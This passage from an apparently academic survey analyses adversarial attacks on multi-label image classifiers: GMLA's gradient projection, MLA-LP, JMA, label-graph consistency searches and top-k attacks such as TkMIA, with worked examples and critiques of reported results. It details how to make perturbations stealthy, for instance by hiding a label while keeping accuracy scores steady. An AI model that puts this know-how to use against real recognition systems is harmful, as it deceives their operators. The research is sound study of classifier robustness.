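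The linear approximation also introduces error. In this example, the actual summed loss rises from 0.95 to 1.02. The logits here are linear in the input, which makes cross-entropy convex, so a step perpendicular to its gradient can't lower it and will usually raise it.

Taking small steps and recomputing the gradients reduces both problems. As the first kept label loses confidence, cross-entropy gives it more weight, so the projection protects it better. If the attacker reaches the target's threshold in five equal reductions of its logit, the first kept label ends at about 0.04 and stays present. However, each recomputed constraint holds the loss at its current level rather than returning it to the original one, so small errors can build up over many steps.

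Rescaling r preserves orthogonality because vᵀr stays at zero, but clipping can break it by changing some pixels and not others. In the original two-label example, the full step is (−0.5, 0.375). If the second input value can rise by only 0.05 before reaching its upper limit, clipping turns the step into (−0.5, 0.05). The target still reaches its threshold, but the kept label's logit falls to −0.02 and the label flips.

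Mahmood and Elhamifar clip the perturbed image to the budget after each step. They also use momentum, combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement, which was at right angles to an earlier gradient but may not be at right angles to the current one. Clipping and momentum can both bring back some of the component that the projection removed, and the next projection acts only on the new step, not on the accumulated perturbation.

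Network training has a similar problem. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) examines whether, in networks trained to satisfy physical equations, a direction that avoids conflict between losses still does so after the optimiser transforms it. An attacker could make the same check by computing vᵀr after applying clipping and momentum.

### How much the projection adds

Unlike MLA-C, GMLA uses a label graph to expand the target set and a projection to protect the other labels. An ablation in the Mahmood and Elhamifar supplement separates the effects of these two changes by comparing three versions that attack the same expanded target sets on OpenImages with ε = 0.05. The first does nothing to protect the other labels, the second adds the unweighted cross-entropy penalty, and the third is the full GMLA.

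| Target labels | Success: graph only | Success: graph + penalty | Success: GMLA | NTR: graph only | NTR: graph + penalty | NTR: GMLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 91.4% | 100.0% | 0.53% | 0.30% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 52.7% | 99.0% | 0.65% | 0.21% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 22.5% | 99.0% | 0.77% | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 15.1% | 98.2% | 0.78% | 0.03% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 98.1% | 10.1% | 96.5% | 0.88% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

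With five target labels, GMLA succeeds almost as often as the version without protection, but it flips only about six of the other labels per image, compared with about 84 (an NTR of 0.06% rather than 0.88%, out of 9,600 labels). The penalised version has an even lower NTR, but it succeeds on only a tenth of the images, and its NTR is calculated only on those.

The graph doesn't explain GMLA's lower NTR. The target-only attack Mahmood and Elhamifar tested, which doesn't use the graph, had an NTR of 0.47% to 0.87% on the same classifier, slightly below the graph-only version at every target set size.

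The size of the benefit is less certain with one target label, where the NTR falls only from 0.53% to 0.32% and GMLA's standard deviation is 0.14 points. It is also unclear why GMLA's side effects tend to shrink with more targets, while those of the unprotected attack increase.

The ablation does not show how much of the gain over the penalised version comes from the projection and how much from ignoring the length of the non-target gradient. A penalised attack with both gradients scaled to unit length would be a fairer comparison. The threshold experiment offers some evidence, because GMLA's second rule is such an attack. Using that rule more often lowered the success measure, which suggests that the projection does more than correct the scale.

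In 2022, Mahmood and Elhamifar worked with at most 116 labels and did not use projection. They called the combination of the graph and the unweighted penalty their most effective attack, but it performs badly on OpenImages.

In 2025, Mahmood and Elhamifar dropped the projection for their universal perturbations and used the tanh penalty instead. Each image has its own non-target gradient, and a single perturbation is unlikely to be at right angles to all of them.

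### Gradient projection in related problems

GMLA resembles PCGrad, a 2020 method for training one network on several tasks. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), PCGrad treats two gradients as conflicting when their inner product is negative. It then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other and adds the results. GMLA projects only when the conflict is much stronger, and keeps only the corrected attack gradient. In a selective attack, PCGrad would also keep the part of the preservation gradient that doesn't oppose the attack, so it would use some of the budget to raise confidence in labels that may already be safe.

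*DRIFT* (2026) tests PCGrad on an adversarial patch, a printed or pasted pattern that disrupts models controlling robots from camera images. These models produce a movement through a series of denoising steps, and the patch is designed to disrupt several of them together. PCGrad raised the attack's success rate from 92% to 100% with three target steps and from 77% to 100% with five. With ten, where the conflict was most severe, success rose only from 14.9% to 30.9%. Because all the objectives in this test were attacks, the results show that projection can recover strength lost to conflicting gradients, but not how well it preserves other outputs. The weak result with ten steps fits the formula for progress after projection, in which progress shrinks towards zero as the gradients become exactly opposed.

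Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) doubt that projecting in pixel space is worthwhile. In *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, they perturb photographs of faces so that several kinds of image generator fail to edit them. They align the models' internal features instead of using PCGrad, which they argue adds computation and can't resolve the deeper incompatibility between generators. However, the gradients they describe are nearly orthogonal, so PCGrad would have almost nothing to remove. Orthogonal gradients are ideal for a selective attack because sin θ is 1, so protecting the other labels doesn't weaken the attack to first order. Their objection is therefore little evidence against projection when the gradients have a cosine of −0.8.

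An attacker can also protect each output separately without projection. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks one task of a network that performs several, such as segmentation and depth estimation. It requires the loss on each protected task to be no higher than on the clean image, but allows it to be lower. After each attack step, the method gives a protected task more weight in the next step if its loss is above the clean value, and less if it is below. Unlike GMLA's constraint, this corrects errors that have already built up, but it responds only after a protected task's loss has risen.

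Projecting against each kept label separately would prevent harm to one label from being offset by a gain on another, but repeated pairwise projections may not be enough. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that with three or more objectives, PCGrad's single pass can end in a direction that still harms one of them, because a later projection may undo an earlier one. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) projects onto subspaces instead and reports an update that conflicts with none of the tasks, regardless of their number or order. A selective attack built this way would need a gradient for every kept label at each step, whereas GMLA needs only two gradients in total.

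## Setting a separate constraint for every label

GMLA limits only the summed loss on the non-target labels, so individual labels can still flip. An attacker can avoid this by giving every label its own constraint, but needs to know how each label's score responds to each input value. The Jacobian, J, is a table of this information with one row per label and one column per input value. Each row is the gradient of one label's logit. For a model with 20 labels and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, J has 20 rows and 150,528 columns.

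For a small perturbation r, the new logits are approximately

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + Jr.

This approximation makes the conditions that Song and colleagues set for a multi-label attack linear in r. Let sᵢ be 1 if label i should be present after the attack and −1 if it should be absent, and let Jᵢ be row i of the Jacobian. The attack then needs

sᵢ · (fᵢ(x) + Jᵢr) ≥ 0 for every label i.

Target labels must reach their thresholds, and non-target labels must not cross theirs.

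In the two-label example, the rows of J are (2, 0) for the target and (1.2, 1.6) for the kept label, and the logits are 1 and 0.5. The two conditions are

1 + 2r₁ ≤ 0 and 0.5 + 1.2r₁ + 1.6r₂ ≥ 0.

The first constraint gives r₁ ≤ −0.5. With r₁ at −0.5, the second gives r₂ ≥ 0.0625, and the shortest step that satisfies both has length 0.504. The table shows how the length depends on what the attacker requires of the kept label.

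| Requirement on the kept label | Step | Length | Kept label's final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.5, 0) | 0.500 | −0.1 |
| Must stay present | (−0.5, 0.0625) | 0.504 | 0 |
| Logit must stay at 0.2 or more | (−0.5, 0.1875) | 0.534 | 0.2 |
| Logit must not change | (−0.5, 0.375) | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Requiring only that the label stay present makes the step less than 1% longer than the target-only step, while holding its logit fixed makes it 25% longer. The shorter step uses up the label's whole margin, leaving its logit exactly on the threshold. The target label's logit also ends on its threshold, so a slight further change to the image, such as rounding the pixel values, could flip the preserved label or undo the change to the target. An attacker who wants a margin of 0.2 on both labels needs a step of length 0.655.

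### MLA-LP and the smallest maximum change

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, built an attack called MLA-LP on constraints of this kind. A linear program minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. MLA-LP minimises the L∞ norm, which is not linear, but one extra variable z solves that problem. The attack minimises z subject to

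z ≥ rᵢ and z ≥ −rᵢ for every input value i,

so z can't be smaller than the largest change to any value.

The other inequalities protect or flip the labels. Liu and colleagues write them as limits on the loss for the desired labels instead of on the logits. The linearised change in loss must be no greater than the loss at the threshold minus the current loss. A target label's loss starts above the threshold value and has to fall, while a kept label's loss starts below that value and may rise until it reaches it.

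MLA-LP can produce small perturbations because it minimises their L∞ norm instead of using a fixed budget. This norm is the largest change to any input value, z, so it can be small even when many pixels change. If the linear program has a unique solution, the number of input values that change by less than z is smaller than the number of labels. Nearly every value therefore changes by the maximum amount, much as in FGSM.

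Under this norm, protecting the kept label in the example does not increase the size of the perturbation. The target already requires a change of 0.5 in the first input value, so the second can also change by up to 0.5 without raising z. Any r₂ from 0.0625 to 0.5 is equally good, so the kept label's logit can end anywhere between 0 and 0.7.

However, using the loss in place of the logit introduces an error. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy. The target label's loss must fall from 1.31 to 0.69, and the linear approximation predicts that lowering its logit by 0.85 will be enough, when the logit must actually fall by 1. For the kept label, the approximation allows a drop of 0.58, which would take the logit to −0.08 and flip the label. Both errors hurt the attacker, because cross-entropy is convex and its linear approximation always underestimates the true loss. The approximation is worst for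 confident labels. For a kept label with a logit of 5, it allows a drop of more than 100. Repeating the step with fresh gradients gradually corrects these errors.

The linear program is also large because it has an unknown for every input value. For the 448 × 448 pixel images Liu and colleagues used, it has about 600,000 unknowns and needs about 1.2 million inequalities to define z. Their computing resources were limited, so they tested MLA-LP on only 200 images per dataset, compared with up to 1,000 for the other attacks.

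### When the constraints have no common solution

A linear program may have no solution. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute MLA-LP's low success rates in their 2024 experiments to this. They explain that the relationships among labels can be so complex that no perturbation satisfies all the constraints.

The simplest conflict arises when two labels have parallel gradients. Suppose the target label has a logit of 1 and gradient (2, 0), and a kept label has a logit of 0.3 and gradient (1, 0). Removing the target requires r₁ ≤ −0.5, but keeping the other label requires r₁ ≥ −0.3.

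Exactly parallel gradients are unlikely in a large network. If no row of the Jacobian is a linear combination of the others, J has full rank, and the attacker can in principle move the logits in any direction. The linear constraints then always have a solution, but it may be far too large to use. For example, if the kept label's gradient were (1, 0.01), r₂ would have to be at least 20. A limit on perturbation size or pixel values would rule out such a solution.

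Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, found that the Jacobians in their experiments always had full rank as long as the attack took few iterations. This suggests that the label constraints rarely contradict each other outright near the clean image, and that the usual difficulty is the size of the perturbation needed to satisfy them.

When its linear program has no solution, MLA-LP produces no perturbation. ML-CW avoids this problem because its hinge terms penalize violations rather than forbid them. An attacker could likewise let each label in MLA-LP exceed its limit and add a penalty for the excess to the objective. When MLA-LP does find a solution, few other labels flip, as Mahmood and Elhamifar also observed.

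### How JMA chooses the output to aim for

JMA, the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack, minimises the L2 norm of the perturbation. Tondi and colleagues split the problem into finding the shortest perturbation that produces a given change in the logits and deciding which change to aim for.

Let d be the desired change in the logits. Under the linear approximation, the shortest perturbation that produces it is

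r = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d,

and the square of its length is dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d. ML-DeepFool uses the same formula with every label placed on its threshold, whereas JMA looks for the d that satisfies all the inequalities with the shortest perturbation.

The square root of dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d is a Mahalanobis distance, which is longer in directions where moving the logits requires a larger change to the image. If two labels have similar gradients, lowering one logit while holding the other still requires a much larger change than lowering both together.

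In the two-label example, the logits start at (1, 0.5), and the attacker needs the first to be at most 0 and the second at least 0. By ordinary distance, the nearest acceptable point is (0, 0.5), which is 1 unit away. Reaching it takes a perturbation of length 0.625 because the kept label's logit has to stay fixed. JMA instead aims for (0, 0), which is 1.12 units away but takes a perturbation of only 0.504 because the two logits tend to fall together.

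To find this point, JMA uses Wolfe duality, which replaces a constrained minimisation with an equivalent problem whose unknowns are weights on the constraints. Each label gets one weight, λᵢ, which can't be negative. Let G be the Jacobian with each row multiplied by its sᵢ, and let hᵢ = −sᵢfᵢ(x). For a target label, hᵢ is the distance its logit still has to move. For a kept label, it is negative, and its size is the room left before the label flips. The problem becomes

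minimise ½‖Gᵀλ‖² − hᵀλ subject to λ ≥ 0,

and the perturbation is r = Gᵀλ. This is a non-negative least-squares problem, a standard type with efficient solvers.

The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of the labels' gradients. In the example, the weights are 0.273 for the target and 0.039 for the kept label. If the kept label had started at a logit of 3, its weight would be zero, and JMA would take the target-only step and avoid ML-DeepFool's wasted movement.

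The least-squares problem has only as many unknowns as there are labels, whereas MLA-LP has one for every input value. Tondi and colleagues designed JMA for other kinds of classifier too, and its general form compares the desired output with every other possible output. With 20 independent labels, that would require about a million comparisons. The multi-label version instead uses one inequality per label, as above.

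If the network were linear, one step would be enough. Because it isn't, JMA applies the step, clips the pixel values to their valid range and checks the labels. If they all match the target, it searches between the perturbed image and the original for a smaller perturbation that still works. Otherwise, it undoes the step, moves a short fixed distance in the same direction and computes a new Jacobian.

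Each Jacobian requires one gradient per label, and these gradients account for the largest share of the computation in models with many labels. In the tests described below, changing about two labels took as few as 1.4 Jacobians per image on average, or 28 gradients for 20 labels. Changing five took about 83 Jacobians, or 1,660 gradients. For the OpenImages classifier, which has 9,600 labels, a single Jacobian would require 9,600 gradients, compared with GMLA's two. It would hold about 1.4 billion numbers for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. An attacker could reduce the computation and memory JMA needs by calculating rows only for the target labels and for labels near their thresholds, since most of the others would have a weight of zero, but would then have to check that no omitted label flipped.

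### JMA's results with five or more label changes

Tondi and colleagues tested JMA mainly on VOC2012, with an InceptionV3-based classifier. They used 200 images for which the model had predicted every label correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if all 20 labels, including the non-target ones, came out as desired, which is stricter than checking only the target labels.

When the attack had to flip five randomly chosen labels, JMA produced exactly the desired set of labels on 95% of images, and ML-CW did so on 90%. JMA's per-label success rate was 99%. The paper describes JMA as about six times faster, but its table lists average times of 79 and 420 seconds, a ratio of 5.3. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeat the 95%, 99% and sixfold figures in the final version of *JMA*, published in a journal that September.

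The definition of the per-label figure refers to the share of labels the attack modifies, but the reported values fit the share of all 20 labels that end up as desired. By that measure, an attack that did nothing would score 75% when five labels have to change and 50% when ten do. JMA's 99% is still strong, with about one wrong label for every nine images. MLA-LP scored 43% on the same test, worse than leaving the image alone.

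The table shows the share of images on which each attack produced exactly the desired labels, and the average time successful attacks took. It uses each attack's most successful setting, or the one with the smallest perturbations where several settings of JMA tied.

| Labels to flip (of 20) | JMA | ML-CW | MLA-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 on average | 100% (26 s) | 100% (470 s) | 58% (1,361 s) |
| 5 | 95% (79 s) | 90% (420 s) | 0% |
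| 10 | 88% (278 s) | 72% (2,184 s) | 0% |
| 20 | 26% (1,677 s) | 0% | – |

In the first row, the desired labels were a combination from the training set. In the other rows, Tondi and colleagues randomly chose which labels to flip, which can produce combinations that never occur in photographs.

With ten flips, JMA's higher success rate comes with larger perturbations. The typical (root mean square) pixel change was about 4.2 levels out of 255 for JMA and 1.5 for ML-CW. (The paper's formula for its error measure includes a square root, but the reported values make sense only as mean squares.) Tondi and colleagues argue that the additional images JMA succeeded on probably needed more distortion. However, with a smaller step length, JMA succeeded on 56% of images at a typical change of 1.7 levels, while one setting of ML-CW reached 57.5% at 1.5 levels. JMA's advantage at that level of distortion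 was speed, as it took 397 seconds compared with 1,461 for ML-CW.

The results on other networks favour JMA more strongly. When flipping ten labels on three other VOC2012 classifiers, JMA succeeded on every image, while ML-CW succeeded on at most 74%. ML-CW's results for two of these classifiers are identical except for time, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

On MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, which have 80 and 81 labels, JMA again flipped ten labels on every image with its best settings. ML-CW never succeeded on NUS-WIDE or on one of the two MS-COCO classifiers, and its success rate on the other was at most 21%. On the MS-COCO classifier where it always failed, 76% to 80% of the labels ended up as desired, but leaving the images unchanged would have given 87.5%. ML-CW's settings probably didn't suit that model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ML-CW made ML-GCN predict all 80 MS-COCO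 labels on 99.8% of images. Making a classifier predict every label is easier in some respects, but it requires far more than ten flips.

These results undercut the paper's claim that no earlier attack could change half the labels. ML-CW changed half the labels on 72% of the images in the paper's main test. The paper has stronger evidence for JMA's speed and its reliability across different networks.

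Tondi and colleagues also compared JMA with GMLA on NUS-WIDE, using combinations of labels from the dataset so that the requested changes would be plausible. JMA produced exactly the desired labels on every image, while GMLA did so on 20%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts any unintended label change as a failure. Separate constraints are the better choice for an attacker who needs an exact set of labels, as long as the Jacobian is practical to compute.

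JMA's tests also used a required confidence margin of zero, and the final search moves successful examples back towards the thresholds. When about two labels were flipped, the typical pixel change in the most precise setting was less than half an intensity level. Saving such an image in an 8-bit format would round away many of the changes, and the attack might then fail. An attacker who needs it to work after saving would have to require a margin and accept a larger perturbation.

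### Why MLA-LP's later results were worse

Zhou and colleagues reported that MLA-LP was competitive with existing multi-label attacks and produced significantly smaller distortions. Its later results are much weaker. It had the failures shown in the table above, and in Mahmood and Elhamifar's 2024 comparison it succeeded on only 16% to 56% of VOC images when targeting one label.

Tondi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels changed, which was one per image in the 2020 test and more than two on average in theirs. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. They used MLA-LP to try to make ML-GCN, trained on VOC2007, predict as many labels as possible. The model predicted at least two labels on 67% of images, at least three on 22.5%, and at least five on 0.5%. Luo co-authored both this study and the original paper, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely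 to explain these results.

Success rates were low in Mahmood and Elhamifar's experiments with a single target, so the number of target labels can't be the reason. However, their version of VOC includes parent categories, so to remove "bicycle" and preserve every other label, MLA-LP had to keep "wheeled vehicle". Those two labels probably have very similar gradients, and in that case a solution becomes very large or doesn't exist. The experiments also limited every pixel change to 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, so a large solution would not have counted.

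The claim about distortion is harder to check against the later tests, which measure distortion differently. MLA-LP minimises the largest change to any pixel value, while Tondi and colleagues report the mean squared change. A perturbation that changes nearly every value by the maximum amount scores poorly on mean squared change even if that maximum is small. With about two flips on InceptionV3, MLA-LP's mean squared change was 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above ML-CW's 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ and more than three times JMA's 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. MLA-LP succeeded on only 58% of the images, so these averages also cover different sets of images.

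Computing limits may also have contributed. Tondi and colleagues limited each MLA-LP attack to 100 iterations and one hour, and successful attacks took 23 minutes on average even when flipping two labels.

MLA-LP failed completely with five flips, more likely because of how it approximates the loss, or because its large linear program left time for too few corrections, than because the constraints contradicted each other. With the same dataset and model, JMA reached the desired labels on 95% of images, so suitable perturbations existed for nearly all of them.

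## Keeping the altered prediction plausible

An attack can leave every non-target label unchanged and still be easy to spot. If "vehicle" disappears from a photograph's labels while "car" and "motorcycle" remain, the labels are inconsistent, because cars and motorcycles are vehicles. A defender could catch this with a simple rule, without looking at the photograph. To avoid detection this way, the attacker must first work out which other labels have to change along with the target.

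Such contradictions are common. On one classifier for VOC photographs, Mahmood and Elhamifar found in 2024 that the penalised attack flipped a single target label on 99.9% of images but left a consistent set of labels on only 68.9%. The target-only attack left consistent labels on 75.5%, although it doesn't constrain the other labels. They attribute this to correlations the model learned in training, which cause related labels to change with the target. Penalising changes to every other label suppresses the useful changes as well as the harmful ones.

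### The label graph

Their remedy is to attack the whole consistent target set Ψ instead of the target labels alone. To find Ψ, the attacker needs a graph that links general labels (parents) to more specific ones (children).

For VOC and NUS-WIDE, Mahmood and Elhamifar build the graph from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. They match each label to the WordNet entry closest to its description and use the more general term as its parent, so "car" gets the parent "vehicle". If a label has several possible parents, they keep the one with the highest Wu-Palmer similarity, a score that rises when two concepts share a more specific common ancestor. The classifiers learn to predict the general labels in the resulting tree alongside the original ones. For OpenImages, they use the dataset's official hierarchy.

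The paper defines consistency by two rules:

- If a parent is present, at least one of its children is present.
- If all the children of a label are absent, the label is absent.

These two rules are equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other. They exclude "vehicle" without a specific kind of vehicle, but they allow "car" without "vehicle", the contradiction that motivated the method. The search for Ψ relies on an additional rule, that a child label can be present only if its parent is also present.

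The stated rule also assumes that the child labels cover every case. VOC has no label for tractors, so the correct output for a photograph of a tractor would be "vehicle" with no child label. A defender who applied the rule strictly would treat that output as an attack.

### Searching down and up the graph

Starting from a label to remove, the search goes in both directions:

1. Going down, it marks each present child for removal unless that child has another present parent. It then does the same for the children of every label it has marked.
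2. Going up, it marks each present parent for removal unless that parent has another present child. It then continues to the parents of every label it has marked.

Suppose a photograph has the labels "vehicle", "car" and "motorcycle", and "vehicle" is the parent of the other two. To remove "vehicle", the search goes down and finds that neither child has another parent, so Ψ contains all three labels. To remove only "car", the search goes up to "vehicle" and finds that "motorcycle" still supports it, so Ψ contains only "car" and the attack should preserve the other two labels. In a tree, no label has two parents, so removing a label always means removing every label below it that is present.

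The cyclist photograph discussed earlier shows why the attacker must deliberately keep the prediction plausible. With "bicycle" as the target, Ψ also includes "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", since nothing else in the picture supports them. In Mahmood and Elhamifar's 2022 paper, the target-only attack leaves both labels in place at budgets below 0.175 but removes "person" at budgets above 0.125, so no budget removes all the labels in Ψ and keeps the others.

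A larger target set doesn't necessarily make the attack harder. In the two-label example from earlier sections, removing the target and keeping the other label takes a step of at least 0.504. If the other label is a parent that must also be removed, the target-only step of 0.5 removes both. Related labels often have similar gradients, so a consistent output can require a smaller step than an inconsistent one. Once the search has fixed Ψ, GMLA attacks the labels in it with its projected step.

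The pseudocode, which is the same in both papers, doesn't always find a consistent set. It removes a parent if fewer than two of its present children are unmarked. This works one level above the target, because the target itself is unmarked and counts as one of the two, but it can fail higher up. For example, in a photograph of a boat and a car, "vehicle" has the present children "craft" and "wheeled vehicle". Removing "boat" marks "craft", which leaves "wheeled vehicle" as the only unmarked child of "vehicle". The pseudocode then removes "vehicle" even though the car is still there. The prose description in the papers avoids this error by keeping any parent with more than one present child.

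Neither version correctly handles two targets that share a parent. If the attacker wants to remove both "car" and "motorcycle", the search keeps "vehicle" when it examines each one because the other still counts as present, so "vehicle" is left with no child. A safer method would mark all the targets first, then remove a parent only if none of its present children will remain.

The OpenImages experiments would reveal little about such errors because they test the upward search more than the downward one. Some labels in each target set came from the bottom of the hierarchy and have no children. The rest came from outside the hierarchy, and for these the search returns only the target.

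### Labels that the attacker adds

The target set may also include absent labels that the attacker wants to add, but the search isn't designed for them. The 2022 paper describes its input as target labels "present in an image". The 2024 paper drops that condition but keeps the same steps, which examine only related labels already present.

If the attacker wants to add "car" to a photograph with no vehicles, the search finds no related labels and returns only "car". The output then includes "car" but not "vehicle". The outcome is worse if the photograph already shows a motorcycle. Because "vehicle" then has only one child label present, the pseudocode marks "vehicle" for change, and the attack tries to remove it while adding "car".

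To add a label, the attacker should also add each absent parent, moving up from the target until reaching one that is already present. Choosing which children to add is harder, because "vehicle" requires at least one kind of vehicle and the graph doesn't determine which. The attacker could choose the child whose logit is closest to zero. Replacing one child with another, such as "car" with "bus", avoids this problem because "vehicle" can stay.

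### Choosing labels by correlation

An attacker can also use statistics to choose among labels. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, suggested that it is probably easier to turn "dog" into "cat" than into "airplane", and left such dependencies to future work. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, turned this idea into a selection rule, using cosine distance to compute a matrix of correlations between labels. In a targeted attack, they choose the target label most correlated with the label under attack. In an untargeted attack, they attack the label in which the model has the least confidence. Both choices are meant to let the attack succeed with a smaller perturbation.

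The choice of replacement label depends on what the correlation measures. A common formula divides the number of images that contain both labels by the square root of the product of the two labels' totals. Suppose 400 training images contain a car, 100 contain a truck, and 60 contain both. The score for "truck" and "car" is then 60/200, or 0.30. If 900 images contain a person and 240 of these also contain a car, the score for "person" and "car" is 240/600, or 0.40. By this measure, "person" would be a better replacement for "car" than "truck", although trucks look much more like cars.

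Correlation is also symmetric and a matter of degree, while the relations in the label graph are strict and run in one direction. For example, every car is a vehicle, but not the reverse. Cars and people often appear together, but a street photograph with a car and no person is ordinary, so a high correlation doesn't mean that both labels must change. The graph, however, allows a boat in a kitchen, which a defender who knows the usual combinations would find suspicious. An attacker could use the graph to find the labels that must change and correlation to choose among the options it leaves open, such as which child to add when adding "vehicle" requires one.

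Ma and colleagues report low attack costs and high success rates, but a later comparison found little benefit. Su, Wu and Zhu tested the method on systems that return three labels in *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting* (2024). In untargeted attacks on VOC, it succeeded 96.0% of the time, against 95.5% for TkML-AP, but its perturbations were about 8% larger. On MS-COCO, it succeeded slightly less often than TkML-AP (99.4% against 99.8%), and its perturbations were about 10% larger. The targeted tests did not evaluate the method's main idea, because they fixed the target labels in advance instead of using the correlation rule to choose them.

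### Attacks on ranked lists

So far, a label has counted as present if its logit is above zero. Image search and recommendation systems often return the k labels with the highest scores instead, for a fixed k. Whether a label appears then also depends on the other labels' scores, so an attacker can push "cat" off the list without lowering its score by raising the scores of other labels above it.

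Hu and colleagues designed TkML-AP for such systems. The untargeted version tries to remove every correct label from the list. Let M be the highest score of any correct label and f₍ₖ₊₁₎ the score in position k + 1, just below the cutoff. The list contains no correct labels if M is no higher than f₍ₖ₊₁₎, so the attack minimises

(β/2)‖r‖² + max(0, M − f₍ₖ₊₁₎),

where β sets the weight on the size of the perturbation.

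Suppose a system returns two of six labels. The correct labels are "cat" (0.90), "table" (0.80) and "chair" (0.50), and the wrong ones are "sofa" (0.60), "dog" (0.30) and "lamp" (0.20). M is 0.90 and the third-highest score is 0.60, so the loss is 0.30. The loss is hard to optimise because it depends on only two labels, here "cat" and "sofa", and can switch abruptly to different labels when the ranking changes.

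TkML-AP therefore replaces it with an average. With m labels in total, the attack takes the m − k largest gaps between M and the labels' scores and averages them. In the example, these gaps are 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, and their average is 0.50. An equivalent formula needs no sorting:

minimise over λ: λ + (1/(m − k)) · Σ max(0, M − fⱼ − λ),

where the sum runs over all labels. The attack updates λ and the perturbation together. The average is never smaller than the original loss, so reducing it also limits the original. However, it reaches zero only if the correct labels fall to the very bottom of the ranking. The attack stops well before that, once its success test is met.

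In the targeted version, the attacker chooses k wrong labels to fill the list. The loss is the sum of the k highest scores minus the sum of the chosen labels' scores, so it is zero only when the chosen labels occupy every position. The loss can also be written with a movable threshold λ, where a chosen label adds to the loss if it scores below λ and any other label does if it scores above λ.

On 1,000 images from each dataset, the untargeted attack succeeded on 98.3% to 99.6% of VOC images and on every MS-COCO image, for lists of three, five and ten labels. The success of targeted attacks depended heavily on which labels the attacker chose. For lists of ten, the success rate on VOC was 86.4% when the attacker chose the wrong labels with the highest scores and 57.0% when the attacker chose those with the lowest.

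The attacker also needs to know how many labels the system returns. When Hu and colleagues designed the untargeted attack for a list of three labels but the system returned five, the success rate fell to 3.6% on VOC and 26.5% on MS-COCO. When the system returned ten, it fell to 0.3% and 3.9%. The attack had only pushed the correct labels just below third place. An attacker who is unsure of the length can assume a longer list, since a label outside the top ten is also outside the top three. Perturbations for lists of ten were only 20% to 24% larger than those for lists of three.

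### Hiding one label without lowering accuracy

Removing every correct label makes the system's output obviously poor. *When Measures are Unreliable* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents TkMIA, an attack that replaces chosen labels in the output with other correct ones to keep accuracy scores nearly unchanged. These scores include precision at k (the share of returned labels that are correct), as well as mAP@k and NDCG@k, which also account for how high the correct labels rank.

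In the six-label example, the attacker might want to hide only "cat". The table shows possible outcomes.

| Attack | Returned labels | Precision at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | cat, table | 100% |
| Remove every correct label | sofa, dog | 0% |
| Remove "cat" only | table, sofa | 50% |
| Remove "cat" and raise "chair" | table, chair | 100% |

Let S be the correct labels to hide and Y the set of all correct labels. TkMIA starts from the objective

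(α/2)‖r‖² + max(0, max over S of fₛ − f₍ₖ₊₁₎) + max(0, f₍ₖ₎ − min over Y∖S of f_y),

where α is the weight on the perturbation. The middle term is zero when every label in S is off the list. The last term is zero when every other correct label is on it. On the clean image in the example, both equal 0.30. If the attack lowers "cat" to 0.40 and raises "chair" to 0.65, both become zero. Sun and colleagues then replace the two terms with averages, as in TkML-AP, which makes the objective convex in the scores, though not in the pixels.

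If more than k other correct labels remain, they can't all fit on the list, so the last term stays above zero. It keeps raising the lowest-ranked of these labels even when every returned label is already correct.

The next table gives results for hiding "person" on MS-COCO when the system returns three labels. All the attacks targeted only "person", but three of them have no term to support the remaining correct labels. One of those three, kFool, is a version of DeepFool for ranked lists.

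| Attack | Drop in precision at 3 (points) | Drop in mAP@3 (points) | Average "person" labels removed | Perturbation (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TkMIA | 10.7 | 13.2 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| TkML-AP | 44.7 | 58.6 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| ML-CW | 46.1 | 60.6 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| kFool | 26.4 | 29.1 | 0.65 | 3.06 |

TkMIA hides "person" as reliably as TkML-AP, with a quarter of the loss in precision and a smaller perturbation. Precision still drops by 10.7 points, which means that roughly one list in three gains a wrong label.

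The advantage depends on having enough correct labels to fill the gaps. Sun and colleagues attacked only images with at least k + |S| correct labels, where k is the length of the list and |S| is the number of labels to hide. Hiding one label from a list of three therefore requires four correct labels, while the average per image is 3.67 for MS-COCO and 1.43 for VOC. For lists of ten, the reported shares are all multiples of 1/82, so apparently only 82 images qualified. The gaps are easier to fill when an image has many correct labels. In the MS-COCO test with five labels to hide from lists of five, every image had at least ten correct labels, and precision fell by 11.5 points with TkMIA and 15.4 with TkML-AP. An attack in that test had to remove only two of the five specified labels to count as successful.

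A stable average hides the attack only from someone who doesn't check individual labels. To calculate precision, the system's operator must know the correct labels for the images, and could use them to calculate the accuracy for each label separately. That would show "person" missing from nearly every attacked image.

Uncertainty about the length of the list is a bigger problem here than for TkML-AP. To be safe, the hidden label must rank below the end of the longest plausible list, and the other correct labels must rank within the shortest. Both requirements are likely to increase the perturbation.

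### Partial success and difficult constraints

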